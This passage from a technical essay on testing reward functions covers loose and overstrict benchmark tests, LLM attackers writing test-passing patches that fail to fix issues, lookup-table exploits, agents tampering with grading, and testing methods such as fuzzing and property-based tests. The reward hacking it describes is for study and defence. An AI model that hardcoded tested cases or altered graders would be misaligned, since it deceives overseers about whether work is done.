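| HumanEval's own | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Enough to kill the same planted mutants as the full suite | 11.4 | 82.9% |
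| Enough to reject the same wrong programs from other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All of them | 764.1 | 76.2% |

The full suite exposed wrong programs worth 12.2 points. Tests chosen to catch planted bugs exposed 5.5 of those points, and tests chosen to catch real models' mistakes exposed 9.7. Anyone hardening a reward should therefore collect wrong programs from models as well as plant bugs.

The reference solutions had bugs as well. Liu and colleagues rewrote them all, compared the old and new versions, and found faults in 18 of the 164. One function was supposed to check dates:

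```
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so this line rejects the 31st of every month, including 31 December. None of the original tests covered that case. If a reward used this solution as its oracle, generating more tests would penalize programs that handle the date correctly.

### Loose tests in training environments

HumanEval's functions are a few lines long, but Rajan (2026) measured the same fault in whole software projects in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. The study started with 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that engineers had checked by hand. The attacker, a language model, saw the issue, the tests that the fix should turn from failing to passing, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch. It then tried to write patches that passed the tests without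 solving the issue.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, at least one patch passed the tests on 14 of the 49 tasks. Rajan reported this rate, 28.6%, in the paper's first version. But a passing patch might be correct, so Rajan then had another model write a short script for each task that runs the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and compared each patch's results with the gold patch's. On three tasks, the attacker's only passing patches were the gold fix, so the rate fell to 22.4%. The check matters even more when the attacker can't see the gold patch, because 31% of its passing "exploits" were then the gold fix.

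Rajan later applied similar checks to newer benchmarks, to training data and to public leaderboards:

| What Rajan examined | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, attacked by Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 tasks | 22.4% accept a patch that behaves differently from the gold patch |
| The same tasks, attacked by Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49 tasks, three runs | 57.8% |
| The same tasks and attacker, gold patch withheld | 49 tasks, three runs | 32.0% |
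| SWE-bench Pro V2, one attempt blind and one with the tests visible | 100 tasks | 23% accept a wrong patch |
| Training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B | 873 passing patches | 6.9% judged wrong |
| Training data for R2EGym-32B | 485 passing patches | 5.4% judged wrong |
| Open-SWE-Traces, NVIDIA's training data | 384 passing patches | 2.3% judged wrong |
| DeepSWE leaderboard, top five models | 1,344 passing patches | 0.9% judged wrong |

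The attack rates measure what can pass a test suite. They depend on the attacker, as the jump from 22.4% to 57.8% shows, and they include patches that may be acceptable alternatives. Only 8.2% of tasks accepted a Sonnet 4 patch that behaved differently from the gold patch on cases the issue describes, and 21.8% accepted such a patch from Sonnet 5.5. The last four rows cover agents that were not told to cheat, and their rates are much lower. Those rates are lower bounds for the checks Rajan used, and language models judged which patches were wrong. The SWE-bench Verified sample is narrow, since all 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

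Some of the accepted patches are lookup tables. In SWE-bench Pro V2, a patch that was supposed to rewrite database queries consisted of a table of the 16 tested queries. Another patch implemented a security option that rejects only the two arguments in the tests.

### Whether the leak changes what a model learns

A test suite that accepts wrong programs could teach a model to write more of them, or it could only make the training reward look too high. Zhang tested this directly and registered the analysis before running the experiment. Two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. One was rewarded using MBPP's own tests, about three per task, and the other using the roughly 105 extra tests per task that the EvalPlus project generated. Zhang ran the comparison with five random seeds, for 400 steps each, and graded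 both copies with extra tests on 292 tasks that neither had trained on.

The copy with the loose tests collected 8.37 points more reward in training. On the new tasks, the copy with the strict tests was ahead by 0.20 points, with a one-sided 95% limit of 0.75 points. Zhang had decided in advance to treat any gap below 1.5 points as negligible. So the leak inflated the reward and had no measurable effect on average ability. Two other model families also showed no average gap above the margin, though one had wider uncertainty.

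Training still rewarded wrong programs, and an audit of the untrained model predicted which tasks were most affected. For the audit, Zhang drew 16 programs per task and counted those that passed the loose tests but failed the strict ones. On tasks where the audit found a leak, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training failed the strict tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. A closer check of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the strict tests found that 47.6% were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, including mistakes in the extra tests.

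Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the model already made. The untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output, and in the largest group of persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. The reward also gave little direction, because a right and a wrong program that both pass get the same advantage, so the reward doesn't push the model from one to the other. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, but that share didn't rise during training. Runs of 800 steps with two of the families didn't change this, although one was too noisy to rule out slow growth.

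Studies of larger tasks reach different conclusions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found that about a quarter of the passing patches in SWE-Gym, a collection of SWE-bench-style tasks, were wrong. Adding tests that catch a quarter of those wrong patches lowered the training reward on the affected tasks by 13 points. The reward for a run trained without the new tests fell by about as much when its patches were graded with them. The stricter tests lowered the scores without visibly changing the patches, so the drop is not evidence that the model had stopped cheating.

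*Arctic-SWE* (2026) found the opposite. It compares two training runs on 4,889 identical tasks that differ only in their test suites. After 200 steps, the run with strengthened tests scored 59.1 in evaluation, while the other run's best score through step 350 was 55.5. The run on the original tests still did better on its own training reward, which is consistent with a model that learned to satisfy weak tests. The three studies used different models, different lengths of task and tests that caught different shares of the errors, so comparing them can't show which of these differences makes strengthening the tests worthwhile.

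### When errors grow, and what the training record hides

A theoretical account of the difference comes from Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They assume a verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of the model's answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. Then

```
correct answers = p · (1 − q)
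```

Training raises p, the average reward. If p goes from 0.50 to 0.60 while q goes from 0.20 to 0.40, correctness falls from 0.40 to 0.36 although the reward has gone up. Writing p' and q' for the rates of change, correctness falls whenever

```
p · q'  >  (1 − q) · p'
```

The left side is the correctness lost because a growing share of accepted answers is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers overall.

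Moya and colleagues find that two effects determine whether q grows. First, wrong answers contribute more to each training update when they make up a larger share of the accepted answers. Second, the features that separate right answers from rejected ones may be even stronger in the wrong answers that pass. For example, if right programs are shorter than rejected ones and exploits are shorter still, a push towards short programs favours exploits. If those features are weaker in the exploits, the second effect opposes growth and can reverse it. In simulations that began with 10% of accepted answers wrong, reward and correctness both improved. With 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and with 50% it fell throughout.

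This might explain Zhang's result. The wrong programs that MBPP's tests accepted contained varied mistakes with no common trick, so an update that favoured one of them would do little for the others. By contrast, Moya and colleagues built a verifier with a single learnable loophole. A model with half a billion parameters had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it earned the reward. They first trained the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were copied hints, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds. On new prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

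Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, nobody can tell from the training logs alone whether a verifier is accepting wrong answers. Suppose two worlds have the same model, verifier and random numbers, but every accepted answer is right in one and some are wrong in the other. The verifier gives identical rewards in both, so the model makes identical updates and the logs are identical. An alarm that reads only the logs must therefore go off equally often in both worlds. Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong isn't enough to correct the training, because the logs don't identify which ones. An update that suppresses wrong answers in one world could suppress right ones in another with the same logs.

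The proof applies to information from the verifier. A person who reads the programs, or a test the verifier doesn't run, adds outside information, and Moya and colleagues call each such label an audit. They use audits to adjust the training updates, pushing against the wrong answers the audits found after removing the part of the push that would change how many answers the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts the same number of answers and fewer of them are wrong, more of them must be right.

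In the digit task, this raised correctness from 2.2% to 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when they audited about a quarter. The formal guarantee is narrower than the experiment, since it requires the audits to cover every wrong answer the model might give. It also requires that the verifier never reject a right answer.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

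Test suites for software projects often reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported on 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks.

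The largest group, 35.5% of the audited tasks, had tests that require details the issue doesn't mention. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the programmer's fix introduced a helper function named `get_annotation`. The tests import this function but the issue doesn't mention it, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour outside the issue. A task from the algebra library SymPy describes one fault in a function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

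These percentages apply to tasks that a strong model found hard, which are the most likely to have unfair tests. Even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, the 82 or so faulty tasks would make up about 16% of the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests were too strict, others were too loose, and some task descriptions left out requirements or misled the reader. The engineers named loose tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the researcher working with agents did so in 4.1%.

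As with the maths verifiers, the model learns nothing from a training task if a strict test rejects all of its attempts. If one attempt happens to use the expected name, the reward teaches the model to guess or remember names. OpenAI saw signs of memorisation in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the issue didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included the version of the project that had introduced it.

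A tester can look for strict tests with a metamorphic relation. Take the gold patch, give its new internal functions different names throughout, and run the suite again:

```
accepts(gold patch)   implies   accepts(gold patch with new helpers renamed)
```

The pylint suite would fail this check immediately, with no need for a model or a reviewer. If the issue does specify a name, the check must ignore that name to avoid a false alarm.

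*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a more thorough and labor-intensive version. Its developers reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. After each repair, someone wrote a new solution without seeing the original, to check that the tests would accept it. The work took 23 engineers 404 hours, or about half an hour per task. Rajan still found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from this benchmark.

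### Where the right answers come from

Generated tests need an oracle, and coding tasks, unlike most reward functions, often have a reference solution that can serve as one. EvalPlus relied on reference solutions, as do training pipelines that generate their own tests. *CodeMidas* (2026), for instance, trains agents with rewards from synthesized tests alone and acknowledges that such rewards depend on the oracle.

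The reference solution, or gold patch, is also useful for checking the tests. Rajan asked a language model to write tests that would block the known exploits. Of 105 tests with a clear result, 65 failed on the gold patch, so they would have rejected a correct solution. The mistakes were mundane, such as importing from the wrong place or asserting the opposite of the documented behaviour. A second language model judged whether each test blocked its exploit. Running the tests could settle 61 of its positive verdicts, and 31 of those were correct. In the run that did not check tests against the gold patch, the judge rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one. The remedy is to keep a generated test only if the gold patch passes it and the exploit fails it. With that rule, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-agent-LM-32B's training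 data.

A gold patch is only one of many correct solutions, though. Of the 873 patches Rajan compared in that training data, 530 behaved differently from the gold patch on some input. Only 169 differed on an input that the issue describes, and reviewing models judged 60 of these wrong. The others differed harmlessly, for example in the order of results, or were unclear. Nobody reviewed the patches that differed only on inputs the issue doesn't mention. A reward that required the gold patch's output on every generated input would have rejected all 530. The comparison costs about five cents of model use per patch, but deciding which differences matter takes judgement.

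When there is no reference solution, properties can take its place. For the function that finds common elements, two are enough:

```
small = st.lists(st.integers(0, 9))

@given(small, small)
def test_common(l1, l2):
    out = common(l1, l2)
    assert all(a < b for a, b in zip(out, out[1:]))
    assert set(out) == set(l1) & set(l2)
```

The first assertion requires a sorted list without repeats and the second requires the right elements. Only one output satisfies both, so these properties are as strict as a reference solution and can't inherit its bugs. Drawing numbers from 0 to 9 makes the lists likely to overlap. ChatGPT's program fails, for example, when 1 and 8 are the only numbers the lists share, and shrinking should reduce each list to [1, 8].

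Properties for larger software are usually weaker but can still find faults that examples miss. Rajan found an exploit in which a program encodes data and keeps the decoding key in its own memory, so decoding works as long as the same running program did the encoding. A test of the property that decoding undoes encoding would also pass, unless it did the decoding in a fresh process.

Graders for tasks with numerical results can also be tested with deliberately broken outputs. Ray planted bugs in toy code checkers, whereas Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific computing tasks, broke them in known ways, by scaling, shuffling, truncating or adding noise, and ran all 780 broken outputs through the real graders. Thirty-five graders rejected every clearly wrong output. Four accepted values that were too far off, and one accepted a table whose key column was undefined, because it checked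 only the number of rows and a minimum value. An AI agent that spent up to an hour per task trying to fool these graders had succeeded on none of the tasks it finished, which included four of the five with loose graders. Broken outputs are easy to make, and they expose errors that an attacker may not think to look for.

### When the agent changes the grading

All of these methods assume that the tests run as written and that the agent controls only the program under test. An agent that can edit files and run commands may also be able to alter the tests, or the software that runs them and records the result. It could then get a reward of 1 whatever the program does, even if the tests used thousands of generated inputs.

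*The Verification Horizon* treats such behaviour as a kind of false positive in which the agent actively exploits a weakness instead of finding it by accident. Its example is an agent that retrieves the published fix from the internet. No test of the program can detect this because the patch is correct, but the model has learned to search for a fix instead of writing one.

The defence is to separate the agent from the grading. The grader starts from a clean copy of the project, adds only the agent's changes to the program, and runs tests that the agent never had access to. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* uses a locked procedure of this kind and reports exploits that succeed when grading takes place in the agent's own workspace but fail under the lock. A tester can check the separation with a relation between two runs:

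```
reward(agent's workspace) = reward(clean copy + agent's changes to the program)
```

A difference means that something outside the program affected the reward. This isn't always an exploit, because some issues can be solved only by changing a configuration file or updating an outdated test. The tester has to add those files to the list of permitted changes. The relation also doesn't detect a fix copied from the internet, which earns the same reward on both sides of the comparison.

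## Why generated tests miss the states an optimizer finds

A generated test can find a bug only if the generator produces an input that triggers it. Suppose a share p of the generator's inputs would do so, and the generator draws each input independently. Then the chance that n tests all miss the bug is

```
(1 − p)^n
```

Each generated test had about a 0.6 chance of catching the absolute-value bug in the room example, so ten tests would miss it about once in 10,000 runs. The chance was only about 1 in 150 for the mutant that rewarded the robot for wasting energy, so a hundred tests often missed it.

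The same formula gives the number of tests needed for a chosen confidence c. Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, use it to explore games in which one action can have several random outcomes:

```
n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)
```

After a large number n of tests without a failure, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that less than about 3/n of the generator's inputs trigger a bug. With Hypothesis's default of 100 examples, that limit is about 3%. The limit doesn't apply to how often an agent in training will meet the bug, because the agent doesn't draw its states from the generator.

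### One square centimetre of the room

Suppose a programmer once added a line that pays the bonus at a particular spot, to see whether the bonus worked, and forgot to remove it:

```
def reward(p, u, q, g):
    progress = dist(p, g) - dist(q, g)
    bonus = 10 if dist(q, g) <= 0.5 else 0
    if 3.70 <= q[0] < 3.71 and 6.20 <= q[1] < 6.21:
        bonus = 10
    return progress + bonus - 0.1 * u
```

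The bonus check would fail on any step that ends in the 1 cm by 1 cm patch while the goal is somewhere else. On the whole-metre grid, no step ever ends there. If the generator instead draws real-valued end positions uniformly across the room, which has an area of a million square centimetres, each step has a probability p of one in a million of ending in the patch.

| Tests | Chance of finding the patch | Bound on p if every test passes |
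|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.0003% |
| 3 million | 95% | 0.0001% |

Hypothesis's preference for the ends of a range doesn't help, because the patch is far from the walls.

Brute force would work here, since a computer can call a three-line function three million times in seconds. A grid with one point in every square centimetre needs only a million tests and is certain to find the bug. But each additional quantity the bug depends on multiplies the number of tests needed. LunarLander's shaping score uses five numbers, and if a bug appeared only when each was in a particular hundredth of its range, p would be one in ten billion and a tester would need about 30 billion random tests. Symbolic execution and formal proof don't have this problem because they cover all inputs at once instead of sampling them, though they have other problems.

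### What training does with the patch

Training takes far more samples than a test suite. A training run of ten million steps is ordinary for a simulated robot. If the robot visited all positions equally often, it would step on the patch about ten times during that run, and the chance of missing it altogether would be about 1 in 20,000.

The more important difference is what happens after the first visit. A random generator draws its next input in the same way whatever the last one returned, while a learning algorithm changes the policy towards whatever earned more. Standing in the patch for a hundred steps earns 1,000 points, and walking five metres to the goal earns about 15. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies the odds of a behaviour by a factor that grows with the extra reward it earns. Suppose that factor is 2, and one attempt in a million goes to the patch at the start:

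| Updates | Attempts that go to the patch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 27 | 99% |

Meanwhile, each batch of 10,000 uniform tests still has a 1% chance of finding the patch. Ray's adaptive fuzzer used the same kind of feedback as the optimizer, keeping the exploits it found and varying them. The boat in CoastRunners also found its lagoon through this kind of feedback.

A real robot might still fail to exploit the patch. If it can position itself only to within a 10 cm square, it lands on the patch in about 1% of steps and averages 0.1 points per step, which is no more than the penalty for running its motors at full power. If it can stand still on the exact spot, it earns 10 points per step. The damage therefore depends on how precisely the agent can position itself, which usually improves with training.

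### Bugs that more tests don't catch

A bug can also survive for reasons that have nothing to do with its size. Running ten times as many tests would not help with any of these:

| Cause | Example | Effect of more tests |
|---|---|---|
| No property covers the bug | Half weight on the room's progress term | None |
| The error exists only over whole trajectories | The bicycle's reward for approaching the goal | None, while the test looks at single steps |
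| The generator makes impossible states | Steps of several metres in the room | More false alarms |
| The oracle shares the mistake | A test that calls the same faulty distance function | None |

In the room example, the reward and the checks can easily share a mistake because they all call `dist`. Suppose `dist` adds the horizontal and vertical distances instead of measuring in a straight line. All five checks still pass on the whole-metre grid, because the bonus and progress checks compare the reward with the same wrong distance. The progress check fails if the test measures distance with Python's `math.hypot` instead. With the goal at (0, 0) and the robot at (2, 1), a step to (2, 2) ends nearer the goal than a step to (3, 1), but the faulty code gives both steps the same reward.

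Generated tests can also include impossible states, which make correct code fail. If a tester draws the start and end positions of a step in the room independently, about 97% of the pairs are more than a metre apart, farther than the robot could ever move in one step. The bounds check would fail on many of them although the code is right. In the room, the tester can discard these pairs with a one-line rule, but a driving simulator has many unwritten rules about which scenes can occur.

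Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a second policy to filter out hopeless situations. When the agent under test crashes, they run a separately trained, more reliable policy from the same start and count the crash only if that policy succeeds. This differential test also filters out any real fault that makes both policies fail.

Experts disagree about which situations are fair to test. For Mountain Car, Kang and colleagues treat a start at rest at the bottom of the valley as invalid. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) recommends looking for failures first from almost the same start, at rest in the middle.

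### Random search against guided search

Researchers have measured how much steering a search towards failures improves it. Nearly all of this work tests trained policies and takes the reward as given, but the same arithmetic of rare events applies to testing reward functions.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used 300,000 episodes to train a simulated humanoid to stand, after which it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the 3/p rule, a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall requires about 330,000 random episodes, more than the training took. When the researchers evaluated 50 versions of the humanoid on random episodes, 36 never failed, so the test couldn't rank those 36.

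Their alternative is a neural network that predicts, from the starting conditions, how likely the agent is to fail. The final agent fails too rarely to supply enough training examples, so they train the network on earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. To search for a failure, they draw a batch of starting conditions at random, run the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat. They compared this with random testing and with rerunning the agent from starting conditions where it had failed during training. The table gives the median number of episodes before the first failure, across five agents per task.

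| Task | Random | Replay of training failures | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | No gain over random | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

With the predictor, the humanoid search took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The gain is smaller when the goal is to estimate the failure rate, because the estimate has to account for every weak spot, while a search for one failure can succeed at any of them. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three took 15,000 episodes with the predictor and 510,000 without it, a 34-fold saving.

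The method assumes that early agents fail in ways related to how the final agent fails. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient when this assumption is false, and they recommend also running random tests, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

Results from fuzzers are less impressive. *MDPFuzz* (2021) describes a fuzzer for policies that keeps a pool of starting states. It picks a state, favouring those where a small change greatly alters the total reward, then changes it slightly and runs the policy again. It adds the changed state to the pool if the policy earned less reward from it or if the run went through unfamiliar states. The fuzzer measures coverage by using a statistical model of all the states seen so far to estimate how unfamiliar a run is.

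Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, rebuilt MDPFuzz and compared versions with and without the coverage measure against random testing, using 5,000 tests on each of seven tasks. Both versions found more failures than random testing on six tasks, but the coverage measure didn't help. The version without it never found fewer failures than the version with it, and found 33% more in the CARLA driving simulator and 175% more in a system that keeps aircraft apart. In most tasks, calculating coverage also took longer than running the tests.

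The replication also found bugs in the original fuzzer by comparing it with a simpler version. In one task, the pool stored references to the simulator's live state instead of copies, so it filled up with states from the end of each run, and new tests started where old ones had finished. The coverage measure's reported advantage on that task appeared only while bugs of this kind remained.

On the seventh task, LunarLander, all three methods tied. The policy failed from about 0.5% of starting states. Mazouni and colleagues then ran four million evenly spaced tests and found that the failures clustered, which should have favoured the fuzzers. They did not determine why the methods tied.

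Kang and colleagues compared five newer or corrected fuzzers with random testing on three tasks. The corrected MDPFuzz found the most crashes on all three, while SeqDivFuzz, which stops runs that resemble earlier ones, found more varied crashes. Varied crashes are more useful for debugging because many similar crashes can come from one bug. Random testing did well on Mountain Car but relatively worse on the harder tasks. The Mountain Car tests varied only the starting position, a single number, so random draws quickly covered its range, whereas the CARLA tests varied 63 numbers. The comparison left out the version of MDPFuzz without coverage, so it doesn't contradict the replication.

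The fuzzers rely on reward to guide their search, but Lin and colleagues point out that a well-trained agent earns high rewards almost everywhere, so reward doesn't help them much. In CartPole, every successful run earns the same reward. Lin and colleagues instead mark the hardest value of each starting condition by hand, such as a high initial speed, and put each new test in the widest gap between earlier ones. This took less than half as many tests as random testing. Halving three million tests still leaves 1.5 million, though, and nothing in the room's task would lead a tester to mark (3.70, 6.20) as difficult.

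Fuzzers that search for low reward are also poorly suited to finding exploits, which earn high reward. A robot standing in the patch earns an enormous reward, so MDPFuzz would keep that state only if it was unfamiliar. A tester of reward code has to search for high reward combined with some sign that the agent didn't do the task.

### Reaching states by taking steps

If a generator produces actions instead of states, the test includes only states the simulator can reach. The generator draws a list of actions, the simulator runs them, and the test checks its properties along the way. Testers call this stateful generation. Because the test covers a whole trajectory, it can also check returns and loops.

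Tappler and colleagues used the idea on agents that play Super Mario Bros. Their program searches for actions that complete the level, backing up whenever Mario dies. The places where it had to back up are close to danger. To test an agent, they replay the recorded actions up to one of those places, then let the agent take over and see whether it survives.

Random moves seldom get far, however. *Tutorial for targeted property-based testing* (Löscher and Sagonas) uses the example of a maze, where the test draws random steps to look for a path to the exit. None of a million random paths reached it, because steps to the left cancelled steps to the right and the paths ended clustered around the entrance. The ant that twitched in place in AntMaze had the same problem. Stateful generation removes the false alarms, but by itself it explores only states near the start, and each test now requires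 a run of the simulator.

### Following the branches of the code

Coverage-guided testing records which branches of the code each input executes. It saves inputs that reach new branches and creates later inputs by making small changes to the saved ones. *Coverage Guided, Property Based Testing* (Lampropoulos, Hicks and Pierce, 2019) added this to a relative of QuickCheck. Its example is the sorted-list problem that troubled Claessen and Hughes. The list [1, 3, 2, 4] isn't sorted, but changing the 2 to a 5 gives [1, 3, 5, 4], which gets further through the check for sortedness, so the tool saves the new list and makes further changes to it.

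In tests on two models of secure processors with planted bugs, it found most bugs in the simpler model within seconds, while ordinary random testing mostly ran out of time after an hour. In the other model, it took a few minutes to find bugs that random testing mostly missed in eight hours. Carefully written generators found most of these bugs in under a second, but writing them had taken most of a person-year.

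Using coverage to guide the tests could find the patch in the room in a few thousand tests instead of a few million. The condition has two parts, and Python evaluates the second only if the first is true. About one random position in a thousand has the right horizontal coordinate. A tool that records the individual comparisons would detect the new branch, keep that position, and vary it until the vertical coordinate also matched, which takes about another thousand tries if the tool changes only that coordinate. HypoFuzz works on this principle, but whether it detects the half-satisfied condition depends on how finely it records branches.

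Coverage guidance helps find a bug only when the bug has its own branch. Many reward functions are a single formula that executes the same code for every input. If a designer adds a term that divides by the distance to a charging station, the reward becomes huge within a centimetre of the station. Inputs in that region add no coverage, so coverage guidance doesn't steer the generator toward them.

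### Climbing towards a failure

Targeted property-based testing guides its search with a number instead of branch coverage. In *Targeted Property-Based Testing*, Löscher and Sagonas (2017) have the tester report a utility value for each input, which measures how close the input came to breaking the property. A search procedure then changes the best inputs found so far and keeps the changes that raise the value. Their simplest procedure, hill climbing, accepts only improvements and can get stuck at a local optimum. They prefer simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse input early on so that it can escape.

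Löscher and Sagonas give an example involving networks of 42 connected points, with the property that no point is more than 20 links from a central one. The property is false because the points could form a long chain. Random testing drew 100,000 networks without finding a counterexample, and a thousand repetitions gave the same result. Hill climbing, with the largest distance as the utility value, needed 17,666 tests on average. Simulated annealing needed 1,548 in *Automating Targeted Property-Based Testing* (Löscher and Sagonas, 2018).

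Targeted testing can reduce the number of tests by a larger factor than it reduces the testing time. On a simulated network of radio sensors, it cut the average number of tests from 1,188 to 200, but its tests ran longer, so the time fell only from 7 hours 46 minutes to 2 hours 12 minutes.

Another experiment combines targeting with step-by-step generation. The inputs are small programs for an abstract processor with a planted security bug, and the step-by-step generators add one instruction at a time so that the program doesn't crash. The table shows the average time in seconds to find each bug.

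| Bug in instruction | Random program | Random, step by step | Targeted program | Targeted, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADD | 2.2 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| LOAD | 324 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| STORE | ran out of time | 4.7 | 1.4 | 0.26 |

Both changes help, and the combination is fastest for every bug. The drawback is having to write code that produces a similar input from a given one and follows every rule the generator enforces. For the 42-point networks, this code took 31 lines, while the generator took 5. Löscher and Sagonas later derived such code automatically from the generator, and on the sensor network it was almost as fast as the version they wrote by hand.

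The choice of utility value is up to the tester. *Programmable Property-Based Testing* (2026) lists tools that maximize the number of executed instructions, to find inputs that make a program slow, or the variety of plans a database uses to answer queries. *PROGRESS* (2026) makes the property itself the goal of the search, on the grounds that a strong property is of little use if generation never reaches the states that break it. For a reward function, the natural value is the return. Hypothesis has a function called `target` for this purpose:

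```
@given(g=spot, start=spot, moves=st.lists(move, max_size=100))
def test_wandering_earns_little(g, start, moves):
    total, arrived = walk(start, moves, g)
    assume(not arrived)
    target(total)
    assert total <= dist(start, g) + 1e-9
```

Here `spot` draws a real-valued position, `move` draws a real-valued step of up to a metre, and `walk` carries out the moves and adds up the rewards. In the correct room, a robot that never arrives can't earn more than its starting distance from the goal, because its progress terms add up to the distance it has closed. The absolute-value bug and the reward for approach alone both break this rule. Each extra bit of pacing adds a little to the total, so the search can increase it gradually.

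A path that passes two centimetres from the patch gets the same reward as one that passes two metres away, so `target` is no better than chance until a path lands on the patch. If the extra reward instead began a metre away and rose towards the patch, it would affect about 3% of the room. There would then be a 96% chance that at least one of a hundred random positions fell in that area, and the search could follow the rising reward to the patch.

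A search can also get stuck. In a harder maze, Löscher and Sagonas found that paths clustered in a few places that the search apparently had trouble leaving. Restarting the search once a path reached a certain length solved this, but too short a cut-off made the search less reliable in a maze with a longer route.

### Borrowing states from a partly trained policy

The agent can generate the test states. A tester trains a policy on the reward function for a short time, records the states it visits, and runs the property checks from those states. They are all reachable, and they concentrate in the regions the policy has begun to favor under the reward. In the simple model of training above, 0.1% of attempts go to the patch after ten updates. A robot that gets there stays, so at least 0.1% of the recorded states are in the patch. Checking 3,000 recorded states therefore gives a 95% chance of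 finding it, compared with three million uniform draws for the same chance.

When the checks take as little compute as those for the room, the tester can skip sampling and run them on every training step. The bonus check would then flag the patch on the policy's first visit, before it had learned to go back.

Recording states from a policy requires a simulator and some training, which the low-compute tests were meant to avoid. The recorded states also cover only what that one policy visits. A second training run with a different random seed may reach different states, and a policy that learns to walk straight to the goal stops visiting most of the room. Mixing recorded states with random ones protects against this, as does using the recorded states as starting inputs for a fuzzer, which changes them slightly.

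Old records can also mislead. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, replaying training failures worked well for most of the humanoid agents but revealed no failures in one of the five, which had learned to handle those starts and still failed from others. *DreamTest* (2026) identifies two related errors in how researchers evaluate such searches. A label recorded early in training may no longer be true of the final agent, and a search that starts from known failures may only find them again. *DreamTest* proposes rerunning every recorded case with the final agent and counting only new failures. The equivalent for reward code is to recompute the recorded rewards whenever the code changes, because a path that exploited an earlier version may not exploit the current one.

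### How much to trust a clean run

The case for simple random tests is that one episode of random actions, or one hand-built step, would be enough for a suitable test to expose nearly all of the simulator bugs found in Gymnasium. Such tests run in well under a second before any training, produce a small counterexample that points to the faulty line, and can be rerun after every code change. A one-in-a-million bug may also be too small for the agent to exploit. Guided tools take longer to set up and, as in the replication of MDPFuzz, sometimes add computation without finding more bugs. Kang and colleagues complain that researchers often leave random testing out of their comparisons, although on simple tasks it beat many of the methods proposed to replace it.

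People who trust only an optimizer as the tester argue that a reward function's one job is to withstand optimization, and that no fixed distribution of inputs imitates optimization. A bug matters according to how much reward it gives and whether the agent can reach it. Training is sensitive to both, whereas a random test's chance of finding a bug depends only on how much of the input space the bug occupies. An optimizer also needs no list of properties, so it can find behaviour that nobody thought to forbid, such as a boat circling in a lagoon.

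This argument is right about rare, high-reward states, but a high reward doesn't show whether the agent has done the task or found an exploit. Somebody still has to watch the behaviour or write a property that tells them apart. Training is also poor at detecting mistakes that only make learning a little worse, as the altered discount factors in CartPole showed. And a run that finds no exploit tests only one optimizer, and a stronger one might still find an exploit. Rajan's stronger attacking model, for example, found gaps in far more of the same coding test suites than the weaker one did.

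Random tests also run much faster than training. A designer who trains first may spend days on a graphics card to find a wrong sign that a hundred random inputs would have exposed in a fraction of a second. If she runs the random tests first, she can use the optimizer to look for faults that only an optimizer is likely to reach.
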